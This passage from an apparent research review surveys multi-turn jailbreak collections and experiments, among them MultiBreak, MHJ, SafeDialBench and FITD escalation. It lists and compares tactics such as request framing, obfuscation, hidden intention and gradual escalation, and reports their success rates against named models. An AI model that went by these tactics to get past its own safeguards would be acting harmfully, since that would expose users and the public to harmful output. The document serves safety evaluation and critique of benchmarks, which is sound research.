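Other researchers let a model play the attacker in a live conversation and keep the transcript. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train come from methods of this kind. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of early jailbreak detection, uses both and describes SafeMTData as about 1,700 conversations averaging 8.7 turns. XGuard-Train has about 30,000 conversations in 13 risk categories.

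SafeMTData is part of ActorAttack, a method in which the attacker model approaches a harmful goal through people and things connected with it. XGuard-Train is part of X-Teaming, in which several models work together on an attack and adjust it based on feedback. Both methods use commercial models to write several strategies for each goal. Song and colleagues say this makes both methods more expensive than their own.

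When researchers replay a saved conversation to a new model, the attacker's messages don't adapt to the model's replies. They can keep the attack adaptive by running the attacker again, but this tests the attack method rather than the saved conversations.

Yan and colleagues also had to add harmless conversations to each collection. Without them, the collections couldn't be used to measure how often a safeguard would block innocent users. They matched the harmless conversations to the attacks by topic, because a detector trained on attacks about explosives and harmless chats about cooking could learn to flag any mention of explosives.

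### How Song and colleagues built MultiBreak

Song and colleagues built MultiBreak by training models to write attacks and keeping only the scripts that worked well enough, so this filter strongly shaped what the benchmark tests.

The researchers first pooled 7,047 intents from ten published lists of harmful requests, including HarmBench. To find near-duplicates, they used a model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Removing the near-duplicates left 3,010 intents. Only 125 of these came from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 requests.

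The researchers also took example attacks for training from existing multi-turn collections, including MHJ, RedQueen, CoSafe and SafeDialBench. When two examples were nearly identical, they kept the one with the better record as an attack. They then tested the examples on seven commercial models and dropped those that rarely worked. The remaining 2,201 examples had therefore been selected for success before the researchers wrote any new attacks.

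Next, they trained three fairly small open models on the examples. Without this training, a model tended to refuse to write an attack or to write something unrelated to the intent. For each intent, a trained model wrote three scripts, each with a random length of two to six turns. The scripts contain only the user's messages, all written in advance.

The researchers then sent each script to four open target models, and two judge models labelled the replies. One judge was Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to recognise unsafe text, and the other was GPT-4o-mini. A simple rule also threw out scripts that met with an obvious refusal. Four targets and two judges give eight yes-or-no verdicts on each script, and the script's success score s is the share of verdicts that are yes:

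s = successful verdicts / (number of targets × number of judges)

The researchers also measured how much the verdicts disagreed, using their standard deviation σ. For yes-or-no verdicts this depends only on s:

σ = √(s(1 - s))

It is zero when all the verdicts agree and highest when they split evenly. Finally, the researchers compared the meaning of the script with that of the original intent to check that the script was still about it.

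They accepted a script if it stayed on topic and had a high success score. If an on-topic script scored too low, they sent it for rewriting as long as the verdicts disagreed enough. They discarded all other scripts. With eight verdicts, an on-topic script with seven successes would be accepted, one with two would be sent for rewriting, and one with none would be discarded.

The rewriting group consists of all the on-topic scripts that worked at least once but not often enough to pass. The disagreement measure σ is determined by the success score s, so it adds no information, and at the threshold Song and colleagues chose, a single success was enough to qualify. They are therefore generous in describing the group as uncertain cases, from which the generator can learn the most.

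Another model reworded these scripts without seeing the original intent, and the researchers accepted a new version if its success score was now high enough. They then retrained the generators on all the scripts accepted so far and tried again with the intents that still had no successful script. By the end they had 10,389 scripts for 2,665 intents, an average of 3.9 per intent.

The other 345 of the 3,010 intents do not appear in the final collection. HarmBench lost only one of its 155 unique intents, while a list called DoNotAnswer lost 73 of 301.

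### What selection on success does to a collection

Suppose that of 1,000 scripts, 100 exploit a weakness found only in the models used to build the collection, 100 exploit a weakness common to all models, and 100 work only on one other model. The remaining 700 don't work on any model. A filter that keeps only the scripts that work on the models used to build the collection leaves 200, so the success rate against those models rises from 20% to 100%. Against the other model, the rate rises from 20% to 50%, and the 100 scripts that exploit its own weakness are gone. The filter makes the test harder for every model, but most of all for the models used to build it.

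The effect can build up over several rounds in MultiBreak because each generator learns from the scripts that passed the filter earlier. The filter also passes scripts whose replies the judges wrongly label as harmful.

An experiment by Song and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the selection matters. They had the trained generators write scripts of two to six turns for 50 new intents, chosen to be unlike the old ones, and reported success rates without the usual filter. These scripts succeeded 15% to 21% of the time on three open models. The scripts in the finished collection succeeded 68% to 83% of the time on the same models, according to Llama Guard.

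Some of this gap has other causes. Song and colleagues don't state which judge they used for the new intents, and GPT-4o-mini scored the finished collection at only 27% to 63%. The new intents were also unfamiliar to the generators. One generator's unfiltered scripts exceeded 50% against one target model on a fixed development set, so unfamiliar topics may account for much of the drop.

The same problem affects a comparison with live attackers. Song and colleagues ran X-Teaming and ActorAttack on their own intents, with one attempt each. Against GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 50% of the time and ActorAttack 38%, compared with 71% for MultiBreak's scripts. But MultiBreak's scripts had already been filtered, while the live attackers had to submit whatever they wrote. To make the budgets equal, Song and colleagues also removed the multiple strategies or retries per goal that the original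 versions of both methods allow. The result is therefore weak evidence that MultiBreak's generators are better attackers, though it is good evidence that MultiBreak is a hard test.

The selected scripts also work on models that played no part in the selection. In a smaller run, Song and colleagues built 880 scripts using a single target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. With Llama Guard as the judge, these scripts succeeded 36.5% of the time on that model and 32.4% on GPT-5, though GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model. MHJ's human-written attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 8.7% on GPT-5. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the new scripts' success rate on GPT-5 was only three percentage points higher than CoSafe's.

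#### How the mix of topics changed

Selection also changed the mix of topics in MultiBreak. The table compares the original pool of intents with the finished collection for the topics that changed most.

| Topic | Share of original intents | Share of finished scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky medical, legal, financial or technical advice | 8.2% | 24.8% |
| Hacking and malware | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| Violence and exploitation | 12.5% | 8.7% |
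| Fraud and market deception | 20.2% | 8.7% |

Song and colleagues say that most categories shifted little and that the categories kept their order by size. But their own figures show that the order changed, with risky advice rising from seventh to first and fraud falling from first to joint fifth. They explain the larger shifts by how hard each topic is to jailbreak, and they take this as evidence that the generators did not overfit. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that the filter filled the collection with requests that models were already more likely to answer.

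Chatbots legitimately answer many questions about health and money, so a "successful jailbreak" on these topics may be a much smaller safeguard failure than one on weapons. If a quarter of the scripts concern health or money advice, they strongly influence the overall success rate.

### How large and varied the collections are

The table below lists the main collections. The figures for unique intents and diversity come from Song and colleagues, who did not calculate them for SafeMTData or XGuard-Train.

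| Collection | Who or what wrote the attacks | Conversations | Turns | Unique intents | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | Paid red teamers | 537 | 2 to 34 | 406 | 0.810 |
| RedQueen | Templates filled with harmful actions | 56,000 | 1, 3, 4 or 5 | 656 | 0.680 |
| CoSafe | A prompted model | 1,400 | 3 | 961 | 0.843 |
| SafeDialBench, English part | A prompted model | 2,037 | 3 to 10 | 1,078 | 0.762 |
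| SafeMTData | An attacker agent | About 1,700 | About 8.7 on average | – | – |
| XGuard-Train | Cooperating attacker agents | About 30,000 | – | – | – |
| MultiBreak | Trained generators, with a filter | 10,389 | 2 to 6 | 2,665 | 0.942 |

RedQueen has more than five times as many conversations as MultiBreak but only a quarter as many unique intents. Removing near-duplicates reduces its 1,400 hand-checked actions to 656. CoSafe started with the same number of questions from the same source and kept 961. More of RedQueen's entries may look alike because GPT-4o had cut each question down to a short phrase.

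Song and colleagues count 406 unique intents in MHJ, which looks too high. Li and colleagues, who collected MHJ, gave their red teamers 240 HarmBench behaviours and 43 questions about biology, so the conversations can have had at most 283 different goals. The count depends on how the researchers measure similarity. Song and colleagues may have compared the wording of the conversations, in which case two routes to the same goal could count as two intents.

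#### The diversity score

The diversity score measures how evenly a collection is spread over topics. Song and colleagues used GPT-5 to group the categories of all the public collections into 26 topics, and relabelled every collection accordingly. If p_i is the share of conversations on topic i, the score is

D = -(1 / ln 26) × Σ p_i ln p_i

The sum is the entropy of the topics, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Dividing by ln 26 scales it to run from 0, for a collection about a single topic, to 1, for one spread evenly across all 26. A score of D is equivalent to 26 to the power D equally common topics, so MultiBreak's 0.942 corresponds to between 21 and 22 topics, and RedQueen's 0.680 to about nine.

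The score depends heavily on the list of topics. RedQueen and CoSafe are perfectly balanced across the 14 BeaverTails categories. A collection spread evenly over 14 of the 26 new topics would score 0.81. After relabelling with the new topics, CoSafe scored slightly above that and RedQueen much lower.

Song and colleagues criticise RedQueen for reusing its templates, but repetition doesn't lower their diversity score either. Copying each RedQueen action into 40 scenarios leaves the topic shares unchanged, so 56,000 conversations get the same score as 1,400.

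The score also doesn't measure how the attacks work. Song and colleagues sorted MultiBreak's scripts into seven kinds of attack. Gradual escalation and role-play together made up 91% of the scripts, while the three least common kinds had 176 scripts between them. MultiBreak therefore covers a diverse set of requests with a much less diverse set of attack methods.

#### A corpus that is mostly something else

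Researchers sometimes build very large datasets by combining existing ones. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) drew on a pool of 268,403 conversations in *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, a study of how to compress multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages. About 235,000 of the conversations (87.7%) come from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train models to be helpful and harmless. XGuard-Train supplies 30,126, SafeMTData 2,273 and MHJ 496. MHJ is the only one of these last three with human attackers, and it makes up less than 0.2% of the pool.

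Some HH-RLHF conversations are genuine attacks. Yu and colleagues list 38,961 HH-RLHF dialogues as a record of how people red-team models. Even if the pool includes each of these once, about five sixths of its HH-RLHF conversations must be something else. The red-teaming dialogues are also poorly suited to multi-turn testing because, according to Yu and colleagues, the harmful question usually comes at the start. The collections made specifically for multi-turn jailbreaks total about 33,000 conversations, more than nine tenths of them from XGuard-Train.

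The counts for SafeMTData differ (2,273 here and about 1,700 in Yan and colleagues' study), probably because the two teams used different parts of it.

### Do the scripts resemble real conversations?

People who build multi-turn collections often justify them as more realistic than single-turn tests. Jiang and colleagues argue that real attackers hide their intentions over several messages, and Song and colleagues write that multi-turn jailbreaks mimic natural conversation. Both claims are reasonable in general, but neither is evidence that a particular set of scripts resembles what users write.

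Song and colleagues tested whether their conversations flow naturally. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate each conversation, including the target model's replies, from unnatural to very natural, and converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 1. With GPT-4.1-mini also as the target, RedQueen, which is built from templates, scored highest at 0.995, followed by MultiBreak at 0.947 and ActorAttack at 0.879. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, MultiBreak scored lowest of the three, at 0.706.

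A template's nearly perfect score for naturalness is a good reason to doubt the measure, which gives high scores for smooth transitions. Real users often change the subject, misspell words or repeat a refused request in capitals. MultiBreak did better on both targets on a second measure, which compares how similar each message is to the reply before it. But a message can stay on the subject without sounding like a real user, and neither test included real conversations for comparison.

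Fixed scripts are also often written as if the target were cooperating. Song and colleagues print the last exchange of five conversations, and in three of them the user thanks the model for its information before asking for more. A real user who had just been refused would be unlikely to write this.

The lengths of MultiBreak's scripts are also artificial. Song and colleagues chose them at random before the generator wrote anything. They present the even spread over two to six turns as an advantage, and describe the scripts as grouped by the number of turns a successful jailbreak required. But a six-turn script that works may contain four unnecessary turns, and the spread is not evidence of how long real attempts last.

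The same caution applies to topics. Song and colleagues say that MultiBreak reflects the uneven mix of attack categories in the real world, but they compare its mix with their own pool of intents, which came from ten research lists. Two of those lists supplied 62% of the final intents. Measuring how often users ask about weapons or fraud requires data from user conversations.

### Further questions after a successful attack

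In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to jailbreak the model in the first turn and then ask it something else, to see whether it keeps answering. Their test, MTJ-Bench, is based on 320 HarmBench questions. It differs from the collections described so far, in which an attacker uses several turns to reach one harmful goal.

The test has two parts. In one, the follow-up is an unrelated harmful question with no attack attached. Each of the 320 opening questions has ten such follow-ups, 3,200 in total, and the researchers ask these even when the opening attack fails. In the other part, the follow-up is a request for more detail about the first answer, so it makes sense only if the attack succeeded.

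A good request for detail depends on the model's previous answer, so writing one individually for each question would have been difficult. Yang and colleagues instead sorted the 320 questions into six styles, such as code, persuasive writing and step-by-step instructions, and wrote 11 general follow-ups for each style. A question about the second step of a plan, for example, fits almost any set of instructions. The related part therefore uses only 66 different follow-up questions, though a model would receive 3,520 follow-ups in total if every opening attack succeeded.

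The researchers tested 15 models with four automated opening attacks. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 53% to 65% of the related follow-ups and 20% to 29% of the unrelated ones, depending on the attack. These averages do not prove that related questions are more dangerous, because the related questions went only to models that had just given a harmful answer, while the unrelated ones also followed failed attacks. Different judges also scored the two sets of answers. A model that resists nearly every opening attack gets very few related follow-ups, so its rate of harmful answers to them comes from a small and unusual sample.

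Yang and colleagues also count the questions that a model refused when they were the opening attack but answered when they came later as an unrelated follow-up. These averaged 9% to 12% of the 320 questions, a gain the researchers call a "free lunch" for the attacker. But the 3,200 follow-ups were drawn from those 320 questions, so each was tried about ten more times on average, and some of the gain may come from the repetition alone.

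## Types of attack in the curated collections

Researchers who build attack collections usually also sort the attacks by tactic, such as using a fictional frame or disguising a word. Each team has its own list of tactics, and the lists only partly overlap. A finding that a model is weak against role-play therefore depends on what the researchers counted as role-play.

### The seven tactics in MHJ

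For each successful attack in MHJ, the red teamer picked one of seven tactics. Li and colleagues had developed the list over dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. The table gives a harmless example of each tactic, based on the password game.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Example in the password game |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly for the forbidden thing | The player asks for the password |
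| Echoing | Makes a statement and asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand it | The player writes that the password is a fruit and asks the model to confirm this |
| Hidden intention streamline | Sends a series of messages that look harmless one by one | The player starts a word puzzle and steers it towards the password |
| Injection | Supplies words or instructions that the reply must follow | The player dictates the start of a sentence for the model to finish |
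| Obfuscation | Buries the request in symbols, synonyms, another language or unrelated text | The player invents a new word for "password" and uses that |
| Output format | Asks for a particular style or layout | The player asks for a poem whose lines spell out the password |
| Request framing | Gives a context that makes it seem reasonable to comply | The player asks for a story in which a guard says the password |

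Some of these categories are much broader than others. Request framing includes code, urgency, emotional appeals and ten kinds of "fictionalization", one of which is saying that the request is for education, curiosity or fun. Direct request, echoing and hidden intention have no subtypes. The number of MHJ jailbreaks that use each tactic therefore partly reflects how much each category covers.

Obfuscation, hidden intention and direct requests worked against all four defences, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the defences share weaknesses. The red teamers' written comments differ more between defences. Against RR they favoured substitute words and hidden intention, and one called direct requests "pretty much unusable". Direct requests did better against DERTA and CYGNET. One person's main tactic against DERTA was a reversed world, a fiction in which the model should answer the opposite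 of what it normally would. Several people recommended fictional framing or acting innocent against LAT.

These comments come from an optional survey with only a few answers per defence, and some of them conflict. One red teamer found LAT almost immune to the reversed-world tactic. Another had a lot of success against LAT with a planet where everything works backwards, a tactic of the same subtype in MHJ's list. The wording or the red teamer's skill probably mattered as well as the tactic, but MHJ can't be used to check this because it leaves out failed attempts.

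### SafeDialBench's seven methods

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) also uses seven categories. The last column of the table gives the MHJ tactic whose definition is closest to that of each category.

| Method | What the attacker does | Closest MHJ tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Scene construct | Invents a protective or beneficial situation | Request framing |
| Role play | Gives the model a character and relies on it to stay in character | Request framing |
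| Fallacy attack | Builds a false argument and asks the model to continue from it | Request framing |
| Purpose reverse | Uses negation or reversed logic | Request framing |
| Topic change | Drifts from a harmless subject to a harmful one | Hidden intention |
| Probing question | Asks about more and more sensitive matters | Hidden intention |
| Reference attack | Replaces harmful terms with neutral descriptions and pronouns | Obfuscation |

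Four of SafeDialBench's seven methods would count as request framing in MHJ. SafeDialBench has no separate category for MHJ's direct requests, echoing, injection or output format.

The two sets of labels also differ in that a SafeDialBench label records the method a human annotator was to follow, chosen before the conversation began, whereas an MHJ label records what the red teamer thought afterwards. The SafeDialBench annotator wrote each user message to carry out the method, while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM played the chatbot. Because people wrote the user's side, SafeDialBench is closer to MHJ than Song and colleagues suggest when they describe it as model-written.

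Cao and colleagues compared the methods on four of the better-performing models. Fallacy attacks, purpose reversal and role play compromised the models most, while topic change and reference attacks had little effect. Surprisingly, the two weakest methods both depend on earlier turns. But each method has its own set of dialogues, and some sets may contain milder requests, so the results are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

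### Which tactics need several turns

Some tactics need several turns, while others fit in one message and just happen to appear in long conversations. Hidden intention, topic change and probing questions need several turns by definition, since no single message contains the harmful request. A reference attack needs an earlier message for its pronouns to refer to, and persisting after a refusal requires an earlier turn in which the model refused.

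A direct request fits in one message, and so do most kinds of obfuscation, role play and framing. Attackers still spread these over several turns, often to edit an earlier reply. In one MHJ conversation, the user asks for fiction, then for changes that turn it into hateful writing about real people. The second message makes sense only as an edit, but the user could have asked for the finished text at the start.

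In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler trained a program to recognise jailbreaks and sorted their examples into eight strategies. One is "sudden adversarial insertion", in which a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation. The attack needs only that message, and the rest of the conversation is there to test whether a detector can still find it. Another is "context narrowing", in which the last message asks the model to turn a harmless discussion into something harmful, so the attack depends on the earlier messages.

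A drop in safety scores in later turns doesn't prove that an attack needed those turns. In SafeDialBench's fallacy dialogues, scores dropped markedly after the fourth turn, but the annotators typically began with broad questions and moved on to specific ones, so the later requests were also more harmful.

### Sorting attacks by how they organise intent

In the review *SoK*, Li and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker distributes the harmful goal over the interaction, whatever the wording of the messages. They completed their literature search in August 2026 and found 45 multi-turn attack methods. Each method can have several of four labels:

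- **Dialogue escalation:** earlier messages make a later request look natural. The word puzzle that leads to the password is an example.
- **Strategy refinement:** the attacker keeps the goal and works on the plan. A player whose puzzle fails might switch to a story.
- **Trajectory branching:** the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to decide what to do in another.
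- **Session splitting:** the attacker divides the goal between separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. A player might ask for one letter of the password in each.

The name "strategy refinement" is slightly misleading because the category includes attacks that follow a plan fixed in advance. An attack in this category may therefore not respond to refusals.

For a single conversation, *SoK* describes the attacker with two rules. In slightly simplified notation, let G be the goal, H_(t-1) the conversation so far and σ_t the attacker's strategy at turn t. The attacker first updates the strategy by a rule μ and then writes the message q_t by a rule π:

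σ_t ~ μ(σ_(t-1), H_(t-1))

q_t ~ π(G, H_(t-1), σ_t)

The ~ means that the result may depend partly on chance. A fixed script stores only the messages q_1, q_2, …, q_N that these rules once produced. The table applies this to the four types and gives the number of methods with each label in *SoK*. The numbers add up to more than 45 because most methods have at least two labels.

| Type | Methods | What a fixed list of messages keeps | What it loses |
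|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | 40 | The order and content of the steps | Any adjustment to the target's replies |
| Strategy refinement | 32 | A plan made in advance, or the path that a revised plan ended up taking | The ability to revise the plan |
| Trajectory branching | 8 | One branch | The other branches and the choice between them |
| Session splitting | 3 | One part of the task | The link between the parts |

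A collection could represent session splitting by storing several lists for each goal, recording which lists belong together, and having a judge read the combined answers. Otherwise, each part would probably count as a failed attack, since each answer is meant to look harmless on its own. Branching is harder to store because the attacker chooses the next branch after seeing how the particular target replied.

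Fixed lists also differ in whose replies the model under test sees. SafeDialBench is a static test, as Li and colleagues define the term in *Beyond Single-Turn*. At each turn, the model gets a stored history that includes another chatbot's replies. A model that would have refused at the second turn still gets a third turn, with a history that shows it cooperating. When researchers replay an MHJ script, the history contains the model's own replies, including any refusals.

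### One conversation with several labels

Li and colleagues published a sample MHJ conversation, labeled "hidden intention", in which the red teamer's task was to get a script for a romance scam. The red teamer says that an aunt has fallen for such a scam, asks how the scammers work, and eventually asks for an example script.

Other labels would also fit this conversation. The worried relative is an example of request framing in MHJ's own list. The conversation could be scene construct under SafeDialBench's definitions, because the user appears to be protecting someone, or probing question, because the questions become more sensitive. It would count as dialogue escalation in *SoK*, and could be "framing and disguise" or "gradual escalation" in Hu and colleagues' scheme.

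Hu and colleagues say the key feature of framing and disguise is that each message may look harmless, while the harmful intent is visible only in the direction of the conversation. This is very close to MHJ's definition of hidden intention, so adding up the "framing" attacks from both sources would combine different kinds of attack.

MHJ's red teamers had to label each conversation with one dominant tactic, even when they had combined several. In the romance scam conversation, the label leaves out the story about the aunt, even though that story may be why the attack worked. A developer who searched MHJ for request framing would not find this conversation.

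Giving each conversation only one label can also distort the totals. Suppose 100 conversations all combine a fictional story with disguised words, and red teamers label 60 of them as framing and 40 as obfuscation. Framing would appear more common, although every conversation used both tactics. The Italian researchers avoided this by allowing several labels, so their figure for impersonation and fiction is not comparable with the share of MHJ conversations labelled as request framing.

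A label for a whole method can also fail to describe the conversations in its dataset. *SoK* labels MHJ as escalation, refinement and branching. Branching fits how the red teamers worked, since they could return to an earlier point or start over with what they had learned. But each conversation in the public collection is a single successful path, so replaying MHJ does not test a model against branching.

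Two reviewers assigned the labels in *SoK* and initially agreed on 40 of the 45 methods. They disagreed mainly about whether an attacker revised the strategy during the attack or beforehand, and whether separate branches informed each other.

### Common and rare types

Hu and colleagues give counts for each of their eight strategies. Their training set contains 48,339 jailbreak conversations, and the model produced something harmful in every one.

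| Strategy | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | 24,392 | 50.5% |
| Escalating manipulation, which starts with a harmful request and makes it more specific | 9,839 | 20.4% |
| Gradual escalation, which starts with a harmless topic | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Persistence after refusal | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| Splitting a task into innocent-looking questions | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | 1,214 | 2.5% |
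| Sudden adversarial insertion | 903 | 1.9% |
| Context narrowing | 253 | 0.5% |

Framing and the two kinds of escalation make up 81% of the set. MultiBreak has a similar emphasis, while CoSafe and RedQueen each use only one kind of attack.

These shares depend heavily on what the researchers decided to include. Sudden insertion and context narrowing make up 2.4% of the jailbreaks in Hu and colleagues' training set but 20.5% of those in their test set. The researchers considered both types rare in existing collections, so they had all 1,198 test examples of these types generated. The increase is not evidence of how often attackers use these strategies.

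Branching and session splitting are the largest gaps, and according to *SoK*, both still lack standard datasets. *SoK* also tests what makes multi-turn attacks work, but only for escalation and strategy refinement, because it found no suitable implementations of the other two types. Hu and colleagues' "task decomposition" divides a harmful goal into small questions but keeps them all in one conversation, where a filter applied to the whole session can check them together.

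## Controlled experiments on turns, attempts and judges

To isolate the effect of extra turns, researchers have to keep an attack's content the same and change only the number of turns, or keep the length the same and change the content. Comparing MHJ's red teamers with automated attacks could not isolate this effect. Several teams have run controlled experiments that do, and others have varied the number of attempts or the judge, which can change a success rate more than the number of turns does.

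### The same attack in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, tested attacks in two formats: as a single message, and split into several messages that each look innocent. Each attack hides a harmful request behind a word code and tells the model how to decode it. In the researchers' harmless illustration, "build an interesting birdhouse" stands for "write an academic paper". The wording is nearly identical in both formats, so a difference in success should come from the format.

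They tested 382 of these attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, labelled the replies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones. Single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and conversations 24.1%, a gap that could be partly due to chance.

Individual models differed more than the average shows. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. Against GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only as a conversation. But 382 attacks on eight models is only about 48 per model, and the Opus percentages could come from as few as 12 successes. Some attacks would also work in only one format even if the format made no difference, because a model that answers an attack half the time will often answer one version and refuse the other. Sending the same version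 twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

A model also has to understand the code before it can give a harmful answer. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the conversations, and six of the eight models did worse with conversations. Some of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance to multi-turn attacks was therefore probably a failure to understand the code.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the 537 real multi-turn attacks in MHJ, combined all the user's messages from each conversation into a single message, and tried three layouts for it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, according to a GPT-4o judge.

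| Target model | Original conversation | Folded, lowest to highest of three layouts | Folded, best layout for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's main claim, that folded attacks beat the originals by up to 17.5 percentage points, comes from the last column, where the folded version gets three tries and the conversation gets one. When each layout is compared separately, folding raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. If only replies with the maximum harmfulness score count as successes, folding lowered the rate in ten of the twelve.

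The judge also scored only the last reply of each conversation, but the whole reply to a folded message. That reply answers every question at once, so it has more places that could contain something harmful. The results for filters are less favourable to folding than the paper suggests. Meta's Llama Guard let through 66.1% of the original conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the folded messages, depending on the layout. Folding did better than the original conversations only when the best of three tries was counted, at 71.0%.

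Even so, the folded attacks worked about as often as the originals, which is surprising because a person had improvised the messages in response to a model's replies. Some tactics worked less well, such as telling the model to carry on from its own refusal, which makes little sense in a message sent before it has refused anything.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Ha and colleagues kept all of the attacker's messages. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed messages from the beginning of successful attacks to see whether the rest still worked. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, and the target model wrote new replies. The attacks came from two automated methods, X-Teaming and TROJail, and had at most five turns.

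Suppose the attack reached a score of v_j at turn j, and sending only the last k messages up to that turn gives a score of w_k. Wei and colleagues define the effective horizon H as the smallest k that recovers the original score, within a tolerance ε:

H = min { k : w_k ≥ v_j − ε }

If a five-turn attack has an effective horizon of 2, its last two messages are enough for it to succeed. Dividing the effective horizon by the number of turns gives the share of messages the attack needs. This share averaged between 50% and 60% for successful attacks of three or more turns. In a larger run on 1,500 harmful requests, 111 attacks succeeded in five turns and needed an average of 51% of their messages, or about two and a half. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

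A shortened attack counts as sufficient if it succeeds once, so luck affects the result, and Wei and colleagues say that replaying attacks repeatedly would give more reliable estimates. They also stress that the attacker may have needed the early turns to find the later ones. Someone playing the password game might try two word puzzles that fail before a third one works. The third puzzle may then work alone in a new conversation, but the player would not have thought of it without the other two. The number of turns in a saved attack therefore partly reflects the attacker's search.

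The review *SoK* includes experiments of the opposite kind, which keep the length of the conversation similar and change its content. Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same harmful request: asking directly once, repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, and using a published method called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), which begins with safe, related topics and gradually becomes more sensitive. The table gives their success rates.

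| Target model | One direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation (FITD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Compared with the direct request, repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points and escalation raised it by 39 to 62. The researchers conclude that how an attacker organises a harmful goal matters more than the length of the conversation. But repeating the request fills the conversation with refusals, and a model that has just refused twice may be more likely to refuse again. Harmless chat of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

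Their other experiment, which deals with part of this problem, gave seven mostly older models the same number of preparatory questions before the final request. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in mixed order. Against Llama 3, attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, compared with 46% when they stayed mild and 48% when they came in mixed order. The steady increase had a smaller advantage against Gemma 2 9B.

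The steady increase did best on four of the seven models and tied for first on the other three, though Li and colleagues write that it did best on all seven. Mild questions matched it on two versions of Vicuna, an early open model, at 96% and 100%, and mixed order matched it on Mistral at 100%. So a few mild questions can be enough against weakly protected models, and careful escalation helps mainly on models that are harder to jailbreak.

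#### Where the experiments agree and clash

In the folding experiments, Gibbs and colleagues and Ha and colleagues delivered the same text in different ways, and their results seem to show that turns hardly matter. In the escalation experiments, Li and colleagues changed the text while keeping the number of messages similar, and their results seem to show that turns matter a great deal. Both results can be true if preparatory material makes an attack stronger and often affects a model in much the same way whether it arrives over several messages or all at once.

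The escalation results are harder to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues. If an attack works because it builds up gradually, removing its first half should usually make it fail. The attack methods may explain the difference. X-Teaming revises its approach as it goes, so its conversations can contain dead ends, whereas each step of FITD is meant to prepare the next. Removing early messages from FITD conversations would test this explanation.

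Song and colleagues' MultiBreak study also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful requests and found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns. In the five topics where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by as much as 44.8 percentage points. But a different program had written the single messages, and the multi-turn scripts had already passed a filter that removed failures. Choosing the topics with the lowest single-turn results also tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of those results will be low by chance.

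### Fifteen models tested both ways

Most published safety scores come from single messages and may not predict how a model handles a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies with both single messages and conversations. The authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and gains from evidence that models need more testing and protection. The table shows the models with the most informative results.

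| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Amazon's three Nova models were much safer under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, even though about a third of single-turn attacks on it succeeded. It was much less safe than Gemini 3 Pro in the single-turn results but far safer in the multi-turn results.

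These gaps don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the single-turn and multi-turn attacks also differed in content. Each model faced the same 2,006 single messages, some of which Cisco's researchers had chosen because they were known to work well. The multi-turn attacks adapted to the model's replies and used their own strategies. The Nova models may have been weak against some of the tricks in the single-turn set. The multi-turn percentages are also shares of attacks rather than conversations. Each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher.

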